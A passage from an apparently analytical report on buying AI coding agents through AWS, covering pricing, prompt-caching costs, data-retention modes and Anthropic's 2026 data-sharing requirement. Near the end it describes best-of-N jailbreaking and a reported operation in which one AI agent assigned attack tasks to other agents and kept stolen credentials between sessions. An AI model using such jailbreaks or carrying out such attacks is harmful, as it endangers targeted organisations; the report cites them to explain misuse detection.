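Administrators still use IAM to decide who has access, but Anthropic sets the limits on use. New customers begin on its lowest tier, which has a monthly spending cap. Once a company reaches the cap, its requests fail until the next month unless Anthropic moves the company to a higher tier. A company with several hundred developers should therefore arrange a higher tier before a rollout. Administrators can also set lower limits for the whole organisation or for one workspace (a separate area with its own access rules). Enforcement of those limits can lag behind actual use by about two hours, and the customer pays for any excess.

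CloudTrail can record model requests to the Claude Platform, but only if the customer turns on that type of logging, which costs extra. An auditor who expects these records should check that it is on before the first developer signs in.

Anthropic recommends Bedrock for some customers, including organisations that need AWS to be the only company processing their data and those that must meet US health-privacy rules or the stricter federal security standards. The two services have separate computing capacity, so a company can set up both and switch if one is overloaded.

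AWS Marketplace also sells a third product, Claude Enterprise, whose name is easy to confuse with the other two. It is a claude.ai subscription for large organisations, so it can include the cloud sessions and code reviews that both API routes lack. It probably suits a company that wants those features and an AWS invoice.

### Kiro and writing the specification first

Kiro differs from Codex and Claude Code mainly by encouraging developers to agree on a written specification before the agent writes code. Kiro's *Move beyond AI coding to agentic engineering* describes three documents: requirements, a design and an ordered list of tasks.

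Suppose a developer asks for a car-park ticketing system. Kiro turns the request into numbered requirements, such as "every ticket has a unique number". It then uses automated reasoning, a set of logical methods, to check them for gaps and contradictions. For example, it can find that one rule makes tickets expire at midnight while another makes them last 24 hours. The developer can correct the conflict in a sentence, before any code depends on it. Kiro then drafts the design and the tasks, which several agents can work on in parallel.

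The specification also provides rules for testing. An ordinary unit test checks a few hand-picked examples, such as whether two cars get different tickets, while a property-based test checks a rule that should always hold against many automatically generated cases. In Kiro's own car-park example, the rule is that ticket numbers stay unique after any sequence of parking operations, and the test is linked to the requirement it checks. Such a test might generate a sequence in which a car leaves and returns within the same second, which a person could easily overlook.

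Kiro's tests sample many cases but don't prove that the code is always right. If Kiro's specification misstates the request and the developer approves it without reading it closely, the code can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. The extra reading makes the most sense for new systems and large changes. For a three-line fix, writing a specification would probably take longer than making the change.

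Developers can use Kiro in its own editor, in a command-line program or in cloud sessions. It also runs on build servers, where it can review pull requests. Companies can manage sign-in through IAM or single sign-on, see usage dashboards and control costs. Because AWS operates Kiro, customers get the full product, while Codex and Claude Code lack some features when used through AWS.

In autumn 2026, Kiro's models included Claude Opus 5.5, the GPT-5.6 family, and cheaper open-weight models from developers such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Kiro did not yet offer GPT-6 Astra, which had reached Bedrock in September, and it offered Claude Fable 5.1 only as a preview for enterprise customers in the eastern United States. An "Auto" setting chooses a model for each task.

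Amazon has also been turning Kiro into a tool for managing groups of agents. In August it launched Kiro Crew (SiliconANGLE, *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development*, 2026). At re:Invent, AWS presented "Kiro Crews" as a shared workspace where coding agents learn from one another's mistakes and successes (Wheatley, *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools*, 2026).

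AWS announced a related tool, Project Code Confidence or C2, at the same event. It extends the idea behind Kiro's tests by attempting mathematical proofs. C2 reads the code and its documentation to work out what the program should do, then uses tools such as Lean, a program that checks proofs, to look for cases where the program fails. If it finds one, it writes a test to confirm that the bug is real, rates its severity and suggests a fix. AWS tried C2 on 22 open-source projects and reported nine bugs in one widely used library alone, but did not give a false-alarm rate. C2 is in early access, and customers must apply to use it.

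### GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin

GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin can all work on software that runs on AWS, but their makers sell them mainly through their own subscriptions. Customers may want to ask each seller whether they can buy through AWS Marketplace and whether the purchase would count towards their committed AWS spend.

**GitHub Copilot** is made by GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company. It works in editors, in the terminal and in GitHub's cloud, and offers models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Administrators manage it through GitHub, so a company that keeps its code there already has most of the accounts and permissions it needs. In early 2026 GitHub was testing a way for large customers to connect models from their own provider accounts, including Bedrock. A customer who connects Bedrock pays AWS for the models but still needs Copilot.

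**Cursor** is a code editor built around AI, with agents that can also run in the cloud. It also offers models from several developers. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds new features to help developers build agents faster* (2026) lists Cursor, Kiro, Claude Code and Codex among the assistants for which AWS planned ready-made instructions on building agents. In 2025, Cursor accepted AWS credentials, which let its chat use models on Bedrock. Those requests still passed through Cursor's servers, so a security team had to approve both Cursor and AWS.

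A developer gives **Devin**, from the start-up Cognition, a task, often from a chat program, and it works on its own virtual machine in the cloud. It can therefore continue while the developer's laptop is off, which Codex on Bedrock cannot do. Cognition has offered large customers a version that runs inside their own private cloud network, including on AWS. The main concern for those customers is which parts still run on Cognition's servers.

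### AWS Continuum connects to rival agents

AWS also sells services that work with its competitors' agents. AWS Continuum finds security weaknesses in code and helps fix them. AWS introduced it in a preview open only to approved customers, and already had add-ons for Kiro and Claude Code in its related security products. In August 2026, AWS announced that Continuum would connect directly to Claude Code, Codex and Kiro (Haranas, 2026, *AWS' OpenAI And Anthropic Coding Integrations To Drive AI Wins Via Security*).

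When a developer asks the coding agent for a scan, the agent sends possible problems to Continuum. Continuum ranks them using information about the customer's AWS set-up that the agent lacks, such as which systems are open to the internet. A flaw in a program on the public internet might therefore rank above the same flaw in an internal tool that five people use. Continuum also tests the weaknesses in a sandbox and returns the results, which the agent uses to revise its suggestions.

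Continuum uses several models and picks one for each part of the job. Customers can use it with any of the three coding agents, so switching between them later would not require a new security service. Customers who use Codex on Bedrock should check how to install the add-on, because OpenAI's plugin store isn't available there.

The AWS resellers Haranas interviewed expected the link to win them business with security-minded companies. They have a commercial interest in promoting it, and they gave no figures for bugs found or time saved.

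### Claude Managed Agents for Bedrock

AWS now sells similar services for building agents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's technology. On 1 December 2026 it opened a preview of Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, according to oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a Japanese summary of AWS's notice. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026), published a day later, describes the service as Anthropic's agent harness combined with AWS's security and controls.

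Companies use the service to build agents that plan a long job, write and run code, and call tools without a developer present. AWS's examples include updating old software and collecting evidence for audits. Anthropic already offered a version on its own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* explains that the harness in this version controls when the agent uses tools, manages its context and recovers from errors. The same version is also available through Claude Platform on AWS, where an agent can run for six hours before someone must renew its authorisation.

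AWS operates the new version of the service, and the agent's inputs and outputs stay within AWS. Its tools and code run in the customer's own account, according to oaoage, and administrators can set permissions for each agent and each session. 杨 (2026) reported in *AWS 联合 Anthropic 推出 Claude Managed Agents* that the preview covers 14 Regions in the Americas, Europe and Asia-Pacific, and that customers pay only for the Claude models and AWS resources their agents use.

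The service competes directly with the OpenAI-based Bedrock Managed Agents, which was also still in preview in early December. Neither replaces an agent in a developer's editor. A company might use one of them to build an agent that upgrades an old billing system overnight, while its developers keep using Claude Code or Codex during the day.

### Why AWS sells competing models

AWS argues that no single model will be best for everything, so customers should be able to choose among many in one place. Ruba Borno, its head of partner sales, said that Bedrock offers more than a hundred models and that AWS sells jointly with both OpenAI and Anthropic (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*).

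Jassy used the same argument to support his October forecast of six to eight leading models. He said each could handle at least 95% of workloads, but they would differ in strengths such as coding, visual tasks, speed and cost. He expected many customers to use several models in a single application. As his main historical example, Jassy said people once expected Google's TensorFlow to remain the leading software for building AI models, but PyTorch later became much bigger (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*).

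That example supports only part of the forecast. It shows that an early leader can lose its position, but not that six or eight will share the market, since one dominant tool largely replaced another. Kiro and Continuum are better evidence because they already use models from several developers, though Amazon built both.

Even if Jassy is right about the models, customers may find it hard to switch coding agents. Codex on Bedrock works only with OpenAI's models, and Anthropic built Claude Code for Claude. A team that moves from one to the other has to change its settings, permissions and some of its habits. Kiro makes it easy to change models, but the team then depends on Amazon for the harness. Shared standards such as MCP reduce the problem, because connections built with MCP can often move from one agent to another.

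### How partners compete

A single model can reach the same developer through several competing sellers. Take a developer who wants to use GPT-5.6 Sol:

- In Codex with a ChatGPT sign-in, OpenAI supplies the model and the harness and deals with the customer directly.
- In Codex on Bedrock, OpenAI still supplies both, but AWS runs the model and sends the bill.
- In Kiro, OpenAI supplies only the model. Amazon supplies the harness and deals with the customer.
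- In an independent tool such as Cursor, the toolmaker deals with the customer and buys access to the model from OpenAI, whose Codex competes with it.

OpenAI earns money in all four cases, but it has the most control in the first and the least in the last two. AWS would rather sell Codex on Bedrock than lose the customer to OpenAI's direct service, but it would presumably prefer to sell Kiro. Amazon is still developing its own models. クラウド Watch's *AWSの「re:Invent 2026」が開幕* (2026) reported that Amazon announced Ergo, an open-weight model, at re:Invent, and oaoage describes Ergo as a coding model.

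Independent toolmakers are in the most awkward position because they buy an essential part of their product from competitors. Anthropic or OpenAI could keep a new feature for its own agent, or sell that agent at a price toolmakers can't match. The toolmakers' best defence is the ability to send requests to whichever model is better or cheaper. Cursor and Cognition have also trained their own coding models, which makes them less dependent on their suppliers.

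The cloud companies have similarly mixed interests. Microsoft sells Copilot, which competes with Codex, but also owns part of OpenAI and receives a share of its revenue. Anthropic was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude, according to TechInformed's report on the two companies' agreement. A customer who buys Claude Code from Anthropic rather than through AWS may therefore still be using Amazon's hardware.

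### The case for buying directly from the developer

The main reason to buy directly is to get the complete product. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve their cloud agents, automatic code reviews and central settings for customers who use the companies' own services, and new features usually arrive there first. This matters more for coding agents than for plain access to a model, because much of an agent's value to a large team comes from the services around the model.

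Customers who buy directly also have one supplier to call when something fails, whereas OpenAI and AWS split support for Codex on Bedrock. Anthropic's faster response mode is not available through either of its AWS routes. Val Henderson, chief executive of the AWS reseller Caylent, told Haranas that Claude models run faster on Bedrock because of Amazon's chips, but she gave no measurements, and Anthropic also uses the same family of chips.

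Justin Copie, chief executive of another reseller, Innovative Solutions, took the opposite view. He told Haranas that most models are now good enough for the choice to be a business decision, which favours the supplier that is easiest to buy from. His company earns money by moving customers' AI work to AWS, but his argument fits companies with unspent AWS commitments or long approval processes. For them, a missing feature may matter less than several months of delay.

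Many Anthropic customers still buy outside the three big cloud marketplaces. These sales made up about 56% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though coding teams may divide their spending differently.

A company could give most developers Codex or Claude Code through Bedrock and buy direct subscriptions for the teams that need cloud reviews. It would then have two contracts and two sets of data terms to manage, and developers would need clear rules about which code they may use with each service.

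## Prices and purchasing

AWS bills Codex on Bedrock by the token, with no licence fee for each developer. If a company installs it for 500 people but only 40 use it, the company pays only for the tokens those 40 use. In its June launch announcement, AWS promised to match OpenAI's rates. It has mostly done so, but Codex users can pay 10% more than OpenAI's standard price.

### Token prices

Input has three prices because of prompt caching, in which the service stores its processing of the start of a prompt so that later requests can reuse it. Tokens stored for the first time (cache writes) cost 25% more than ordinary input, and reused tokens (cache reads) cost 90% to 95% less.

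The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, taken from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* and, for the newest models, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The GPT-6.2 cache-write prices are calculated from OpenAI's top-speed rates, which are six times the standard ones.

| Model and seller | Ordinary input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
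|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | $10.00 | $12.50 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Bedrock, one Region | $11.00 | $13.75 | $1.10 | $55.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI | $8.00 | $10.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI | $2.00 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

AWS charges OpenAI's standard rate for GPT-6 Astra only when the customer lets it process requests anywhere in the world. Processing in one Region costs 10% more. Codex users on AWS pay the higher price because Codex sends its requests to the Mantle endpoint, which offers this model only in Oregon and without cross-Region routing. OpenAI adds the same 10% when a direct customer asks for processing in a particular region, so the two sellers charge the same for regional processing. However, a company that doesn't care where its code is processed still pays the extra 10%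 when it uses Codex through AWS.

A company may be able to get around this by manually pointing Codex at AWS's Runtime endpoint, though OpenAI's instructions don't cover doing so. In August, AWS added the Responses API and cross-Region routing to that endpoint for the GPT-5.6 models (*Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing*, 2026).

From either seller, the price of GPT-6 Astra doubles for input and rises by half for output when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. OpenAI also offers discounts that Bedrock lacks for this model. For GPT-6.2 and some other models, direct customers pay 30% less for background requests that can wait up to two hours, and 40% less for those that can wait up to eight. These delays are too long for interactive coding, but a company that runs large code migrations overnight could save a good deal.

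Prices within each tier fell quickly in 2026. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%, and Bedrock followed the same day (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models*, 2026). Bedrock also matched a cut to GPT-5.6 Sol on 21 August, from $5 to $4 for input and from $30 to $20 for output (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026). A month later OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half that price (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). But the price of the best model rose in September, when GPT-6 Astra arrived at double the list price of the previous flagship, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a computing vendor.

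Companies should therefore check which model is set in their settings files. OpenAI's late-summer instructions for Bedrock recommend GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI offered a promotional price for that model only until 30 November, and even then it cost twice as much as GPT-6.2 Sol. If OpenAI has returned to the launch price, GPT-5.6 Sol now costs two and a half times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol for input and three times as much for output.

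### What a long session costs

The cost of a session is the sum of four products:

cost = (ordinary input × its price) + (cache writes × their price) + (cache reads × their price) + (output × its price)

Suppose a developer asks Codex to replace an old logging library, and the job takes forty requests. The first contains 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and project notes. Each later request repeats the whole conversation and adds 2,000 tokens, made up of the model's last reply and the result of its last command. Each reply is 500 tokens long.

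Codex sends 2.36 million input tokens in total, but only 98,000 of them are new. If caching works perfectly, Bedrock writes each new token to the cache once and reads it from there every time afterwards. With GPT-6 Astra in one Region, the developer's company pays:

- **Cache writes:** 98,000 tokens at $13.75 per million, or $1.35.
- **Cache reads:** 2,262,000 tokens at $1.10 per million, or $2.49.
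- **Output:** 20,000 tokens at $55 per million, or $1.10.

The total is $4.94. If Bedrock stored the whole prompt on every request but never found a match for it, all 2.36 million input tokens would become cache writes. These would cost $32.45 and bring the total to $33.55, nearly seven times as much for the same edits and test results. Without any caching, the session would cost $27.06, which is $6.49 less than with failed caching.

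The same session costs much less with newer or smaller models. The GPT-6.2 figures here assume OpenAI's rates plus a 10% surcharge for processing in one Region. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison site's price page, lists that surcharge for GPT-6.2 Astra on Bedrock in Northern Virginia.

| Model | Caching works | No caching | Writes but no reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $4.94 | $27.06 | $33.55 |
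| GPT-6.2 Astra | $2.95 | $21.65 | $26.84 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.74 | $5.41 | $6.71 |

*Don't Break the Cache* (2026), a guide to Codex costs, points out that without caching, the cost grows with the square of the session's length, because each request repeats everything before it. If the logging job took eighty requests instead of forty, Codex would send 3.4 times as many input tokens. Starting a new session for each task avoids much of this growth.

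Reasoning can also cost more than the conversation itself. According to OpenAI's billing help, higher reasoning effort doesn't change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens. If GPT-6 Astra used another 2,500 reasoning tokens before each reply, output would cost $6.60 instead of $1.10, more than all the input in the well-cached session.

Vaughan calculated a simpler example in July, in which Codex sends a fixed 50,000-token prompt twenty times. At the prices then, caching cut the total cost by 84%, from $5.00 to $0.79. He left out the growing conversation and the output. Caching still saves 82% in the forty-request session, which includes both.

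### When caching fails

A cache match must start at the first token. According to LiteLLM, whose gateway some companies place in front of Bedrock, the service reuses stored work from an earlier request only up to the point where the new request differs. If a tool puts the current time at the top of every prompt, nothing after the time will match.

LiteLLM described this mechanism after a fault in its gateway broke caching for Claude Code on Bedrock. Anthropic had changed how its new models and Claude Code used system messages, and the gateway did not translate the new format correctly. Companies that add a gateway to control costs should check that caching still works with the gateway in place.

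Breaks can also raise costs. OpenAI's models on Bedrock keep a cache entry for at least 30 minutes. If a developer takes a longer break when the conversation has reached 60,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra may have to process all of it again, which would cost 83 cents instead of 7.

AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* describes implicit caching, in which Bedrock tries to find reusable text automatically, and explicit caching, in which the program marks the parts to store. AWS and OpenAI introduced explicit caching for GPT-5.6 on Bedrock in a joint post (Dickens, *Introducing explicit prompt caching for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*), but developers using Codex benefit from it only if Codex adds the markers.

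In August, the GitHub user Apexethdev complained about missing cache controls and blamed their absence for high cache-write charges with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one user's account, and implicit caching may work well enough for others. It is unclear whether a later version of Codex fixed the problem.

A company can run a short trial to see whether prompt caching saves it money. A user in the Cursor forum thread *Enable Prompt Caching for Claude Models via AWS Bedrock* explains that CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, counts cache reads and writes separately for each model. If caching is working, reads should far outnumber writes in a long session. If writes are high and reads are close to zero, the company is paying the 25% premium on cache writes and saving almost nothing. The thread concerns Claude, so Codex users would first need to confirm that the same counts appear for requests through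 Mantle.

### Who gains from committed spend

Codex on Bedrock is cheapest for a company that would otherwise leave part of its AWS commitment unused. Suppose a company has agreed to spend $10 million this year and is on course to spend $9.4 million. If its contract requires it to pay the shortfall, it can use up to $600,000 of Codex at no extra cost.

Bedrock usage seems to count in full toward a customer's AWS spending commitment. Ryan Ries of Mission Cloud, an AWS reseller, said that it consumes the commitment "at full value", as AWS's own services do (Haranas (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock ‘Economics’ And AWS Cost Savings Fueling AI Workloads*). A negotiated AWS discount may not lower the price of OpenAI's tokens, however, so buyers should ask about commitments and discounts separately.

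A company that will meet its AWS spending commitment anyway gains only convenience from buying Codex through AWS. For a company that would otherwise fall short, the savings can be temporary, because it could agree to a smaller commitment when its contract is renewed. Codex would then cost as much through AWS as anywhere else.

Light users benefit because there is no fixed fee. Three sessions a month like the one above cost about $2.20 with GPT-6.2 Sol, far less than a typical $20 subscription. For heavy users, a subscription can be cheaper. A developer who runs four such sessions on each of 21 working days would spend about $62 a month with GPT-6.2 Sol and about $248 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A $200 subscription would cost less than the Astra sessions, if its limits allow that much use.

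### How rivals charge

Most competing agents have a monthly fee, plus limits or charges for heavy use. The subscription prices in this table are list prices from late 2025, so buyers should check current prices before they budget.

| Product | Fixed monthly fee | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on Bedrock | None | Company pays for every token |
| Codex with a personal ChatGPT plan | $20 or $200 | Plan limits apply |
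| Claude Code on Bedrock | None | Company pays for every token |
| Claude Code with a personal Claude plan | $20, $100 or $200 | Plan limits apply |
| Kiro | $20, $40 or $200 | Extra credits at 4 cents each |
| GitHub Copilot for companies | $19 or $39 per user | Extra charges above an allowance |
| Cursor | $20 for individuals, $40 per user for teams | Extra charges above an allowance |

On Bedrock, Claude Code and Codex cost about the same when running their top models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same list price, $8 for input and $40 for output, according to Willison (2026) in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. One tier down, OpenAI is cheaper. Claude Sonnet 5 has cost $3 and $15 since its promotional price ended in August, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list, compared with $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Models with the same list price can still cost different amounts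 per task, because they divide text into tokens differently and take different numbers of steps to finish.

Flat fees have become harder to find, probably because agents use many more tokens than autocomplete. A seller that charges everyone $20 loses money on the people who run agents all day. Cursor changed first, in June 2025, when it replaced a monthly allowance of 500 requests with a dollar amount of model use. It apologised and offered refunds after customers ran up unexpected charges. GitHub scheduled a switch from "premium requests" to token-based credits for June 2026.

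OpenAI has made the same change for large customers, replacing per-message rates with token rates on its token-based ChatGPT Enterprise agreements. A company on such an agreement doesn't get the bargain that a heavy user may find in a personal plan. But unlike Bedrock's pricing formula, the agreement's formula has no charge for cache writes, so a caching failure costs the ordinary input price instead of 25% more.

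### ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS Marketplace

AWS customers have had a second way to buy Codex since 9 November 2026, when ChatGPT Enterprise, which includes Codex, went on sale in AWS Marketplace. In *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*, OpenAI promises Marketplace customers the same models and features as direct customers, with new features arriving at the same time.

That should include the cloud agents and automatic code reviews that Codex lacks on Bedrock, although OpenAI's announcement doesn't list Codex's features one by one. A company that wants those features and an AWS invoice should probably choose this option, but OpenAI, not Amazon, runs the service. Developers who need AWS to process their requests still need Codex on Bedrock.

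OpenAI says "eligible" spending on ChatGPT Enterprise counts towards AWS commitments. Buyers should check how much of their purchase qualifies, because AWS's discount contracts have often let Marketplace purchases fill only part of a commitment, commonly up to 25%. Bedrock use does not appear to have such a cap.

John Peterson, chief technology officer of the security company Sophos, told OpenAI that buying through one channel and using existing spending commitments "removes friction" from adopting AI (Newsroom America, *ChatGPT Enterprise Launches in AWS Marketplace*, 2026). OpenAI also has an interest in those commitments. Its head of partnerships, Colleen Kapase, told Haranas that cloud companies' customers have already committed "large budgets" to them (*OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*, 2026).

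### Budget overruns and the new Bedrock controls

Many companies have found AI more expensive than they planned, though it is hard to say how much of this is due to coding agents. The data-software company Cloudera reported in October 2026 that 89% of businesses had cut back or redesigned AI projects because of cost, according to 何 (2026) in *AWS 推出全新 AI 控管功能*. The figure covers all kinds of AI and combines firms that abandoned part of a project with firms that only changed a design, which may be ordinary cost control.

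AWS responded on 1 December with Amazon Bedrock Gateway, which lets administrators choose which models each person or group may use and set their spending limit in dollars. *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Kelly, 2026) reports AWS's example of a higher limit for research staff than for accountants. The gateway checks the budget before a request reaches the model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能* (2026). This should prevent the overspending that delayed enforcement can cause on Claude Platform on AWS.

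A hard limit can stop Codex in the middle of a task, for example at the thirtieth of forty requests. Companies will probably want to warn developers well before they reach the limit. They should also confirm that the gateway covers requests Codex sends through Mantle.

AWS announced smart routing at the same time. It estimates each request's difficulty and sends easier ones to cheaper models. AWS's benchmarks showed savings of 40% to 50% compared with sending every request to the strongest model in the same family. Customers need approval to join the preview, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026).

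The savings may be smaller in coding sessions, because one model can't reuse another's cache. Suppose a conversation has reached 60,000 tokens and the router switches from GPT-6.2 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra could have read the conversation from its cache for less than 3 cents, but Sol has to process it from scratch for about 17 cents. The switch still saves money if Sol also handles the next few requests. Switching back and forth on every request could cost more than using Astra throughout. Codex already lets developers avoid this by choosing a model at the start of each task.

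## What happens to customers' code and prompts

Some of the text a coding agent sends to a model is sensitive. Source code may be a company's most valuable property, and a command that prints a settings file can put a database password into the prompt. Before they approve an agent, security and legal teams therefore ask what happens to this text.

Many customers would rather not let another company hold their data. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, large companies have to tell all their customers about each new data supplier and update their contracts. Bedrock spared them this work by guaranteeing that only AWS, which they had already approved, would handle the data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* credited that guarantee with getting Bedrock through procurement and legal review.

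### Training, retention, review and sharing

A promise to keep code private can refer to four different things. Training use means using the code to improve future models. Retention means keeping a copy after the model has responded. Human review means that a person may read the copy, and sharing means that the model's developer receives it. A promise about one doesn't cover the others. For example, a supplier can keep prompts for a month without training on them, and AWS staff could read a prompt that the model's developer never receives.

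AWS says that customers' code and prompts in Codex on Bedrock are not used for training. AWS (2026) made that promise for GPT-5.4 in June, and its *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock* repeated it in September. In December, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) stated more broadly that neither AWS nor the model providers train on customers' content.

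AWS also doesn't share the data with OpenAI. AWS itself may keep a request and its response for up to 30 days if an automated filter flags the request as possible abuse. Software checks the flagged material, and AWS's terms for OpenAI's models don't call for AWS staff to read it. The exception is suspected child sexual abuse imagery, which AWS may store, review and report to the authorities.

### The 30-day rule for OpenAI's models

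AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* applies the 30-day rule to all OpenAI models except four open-weight ones. The rule therefore covers every model that OpenAI currently supports in Codex on Bedrock, as well as GPT-6 Astra.

One flagged request can contain a lot of code, because a request late in a task may repeat every file that Codex has opened so far. Security engineers are probably the most likely to trigger the filter, since a legitimate test of their company's own login page can look much like an attack. AWS's documentation gives no figure for how often ordinary work triggers the filter.

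Eligible customers can ask their AWS account team for zero data retention, under which AWS keeps no data, even if it is flagged. AWS decides with the model's developer whether to grant this for each account and model.

The Responses API, which Codex uses, can also store a response so that a program can fetch it later. On Bedrock this `store` option is on by default unless the customer has chosen zero retention. Turning it off removes the copy the customer can fetch, but AWS may still keep data for safety checks. Companies should check which `store` value their version of Codex sends.

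### Bedrock's retention modes

Customers control retention with a setting that AWS's *Data retention* calls a mode. From strictest to most permissive, the modes are:

| Mode | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `none` | AWS stores nothing. Bedrock blocks any model that requires retention. |
| `default` | AWS follows the model's own policy and may keep data to detect abuse. |
| `aws_review` | AWS staff may also read retained data, if the model's developer requires human review. |
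| `provider_data_share` | This older setting once let AWS pass data to the developer. AWS now treats it like `aws_review`. |

The mode sets an upper limit on what the customer allows. If a model doesn't need retention, AWS keeps nothing, even when the account permits human review. New accounts start with a fifth value, `inherit`, which uses the model's default.

A company can set the mode for a whole account or for one project, and the project's setting takes priority. The account setting applies only in the Region where an administrator sets it. For example, a company might set `none` in Ohio, where its developers use GPT-5.6 Sol, and a team might later switch to GPT-6 Astra, which Codex can reach only in Oregon. Unless someone has also changed the account setting in Oregon, it is still `inherit`, and AWS may keep flagged requests there.

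If a company sets `none` everywhere, Bedrock will probably refuse Codex's requests to any OpenAI model for which AWS hasn't approved the account for zero retention. AWS adds `none` to a model's permitted modes when it grants that approval, and administrators can check with a single API call that lists the modes each model permits. A company that accepts automated abuse checks but not human review can use a service control policy, of which AWS publishes an example, that forbids `aws_review` and leaves `default` available.

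These settings don't cover data that leaves by other routes. If Codex runs a command that uploads a file, or sends text to an outside tool through MCP, the company that receives it applies its own terms.

### OpenAI's terms on the direct route

OpenAI keeps more customer data by default than AWS does. When customers use Codex with an API key, OpenAI logs all use to monitor for abuse, whether or not a filter flags it. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a safety need requires it. The Responses API also stores responses for 30 days by default. OpenAI has not trained its models on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opted in.

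Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs. OpenAI may withdraw this arrangement for a particular customer and model, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. Even with zero retention, prompt caching can leave encrypted data on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours. The Agents API isn't eligible for zero retention.

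When developers sign in with ChatGPT instead of an API key, the terms of their ChatGPT plan apply. A company comparing Bedrock with buying directly from OpenAI therefore first needs to know which sign-in its developers would use.

### June 2026: Anthropic requires data sharing

Bedrock's guarantee changed on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had never received customers' prompts to earlier Claude models on Bedrock. The two new models share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and Mythos is only for vetted organisations. AWS told customers that they had to select the `provider_data_share` mode before using Fable 5, and that Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* listed no other mode for either model.

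Anthropic's reason was that some misuse can't be detected from a single exchange. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. The series is plainly an attack, even though any one request might look like just an odd question. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also involve many small tasks. A supplier that deletes each prompt immediately can't compare it with later ones.

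Attacks of this kind do happen. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites Anthropic's threat report for September, which described an operation against about 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Such attacks are a reason to keep records somewhere, but they don't establish that Anthropic has to receive them, and Anthropic later designed a system in which it doesn't.

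Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, made the fullest case against the change. Farris argued that companies had chosen Bedrock as a neutral party between themselves and the model developers, and that without that neutrality it was just "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". Anthropic became a sub-processor, another company that handles data on a supplier's behalf, so customers would have to revise their data agreements and reconsider the legal basis for each use. Some hospitals and health companies also didn't know whether the required US health-privacy agreement they had signed with AWS would cover Anthropic.

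Farris also warned that the US CLOUD Act could force Anthropic to hand over European customers' data. Amazon is also a US company, so those customers already faced some of this risk, but the new terms added a second company that could receive such an order.

AWS and Anthropic gave different accounts of where the data would be. AWS warned that the data would leave "AWS's data and security boundary", while Anthropic said on its support page that retained data from Bedrock stayed in AWS. Farris suggested that both could be true if AWS stored the data and Anthropic's reviewers read it there, but this was a guess, and a customer's lawyer would have needed confirmation.

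Much of the anger was about the launch itself. AWS released the models and the data-sharing switch together, without warning security teams. It published instructions for turning sharing on, but released the policy for blocking it later, without an announcement. Anyone with a suitable key could change the setting for a whole account. CloudTrail records activity on Mantle under a separate name, so monitoring that covered only the older Bedrock services would have missed the change. Codex also uses Mantle, so its customers' monitoring needs to cover Mantle too.

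The requirement that critics objected to applied to only two models, and Bedrock refused requests to them until the customer opted in. InfoQ quoted a Reddit user who pointed out that Anthropic would keep the data for safety checks, not to train its next model. That difference matters, but it didn't help companies whose contracts forbid sharing data for any purpose.

The models were available for three days before AWS withdrew them on 12 June at Anthropic's request. Anthropic cited a US government export-control directive, which was unrelated to the data terms. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* later announced the return of Fable 5 with stronger guardrails.

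### August and September: the terms change

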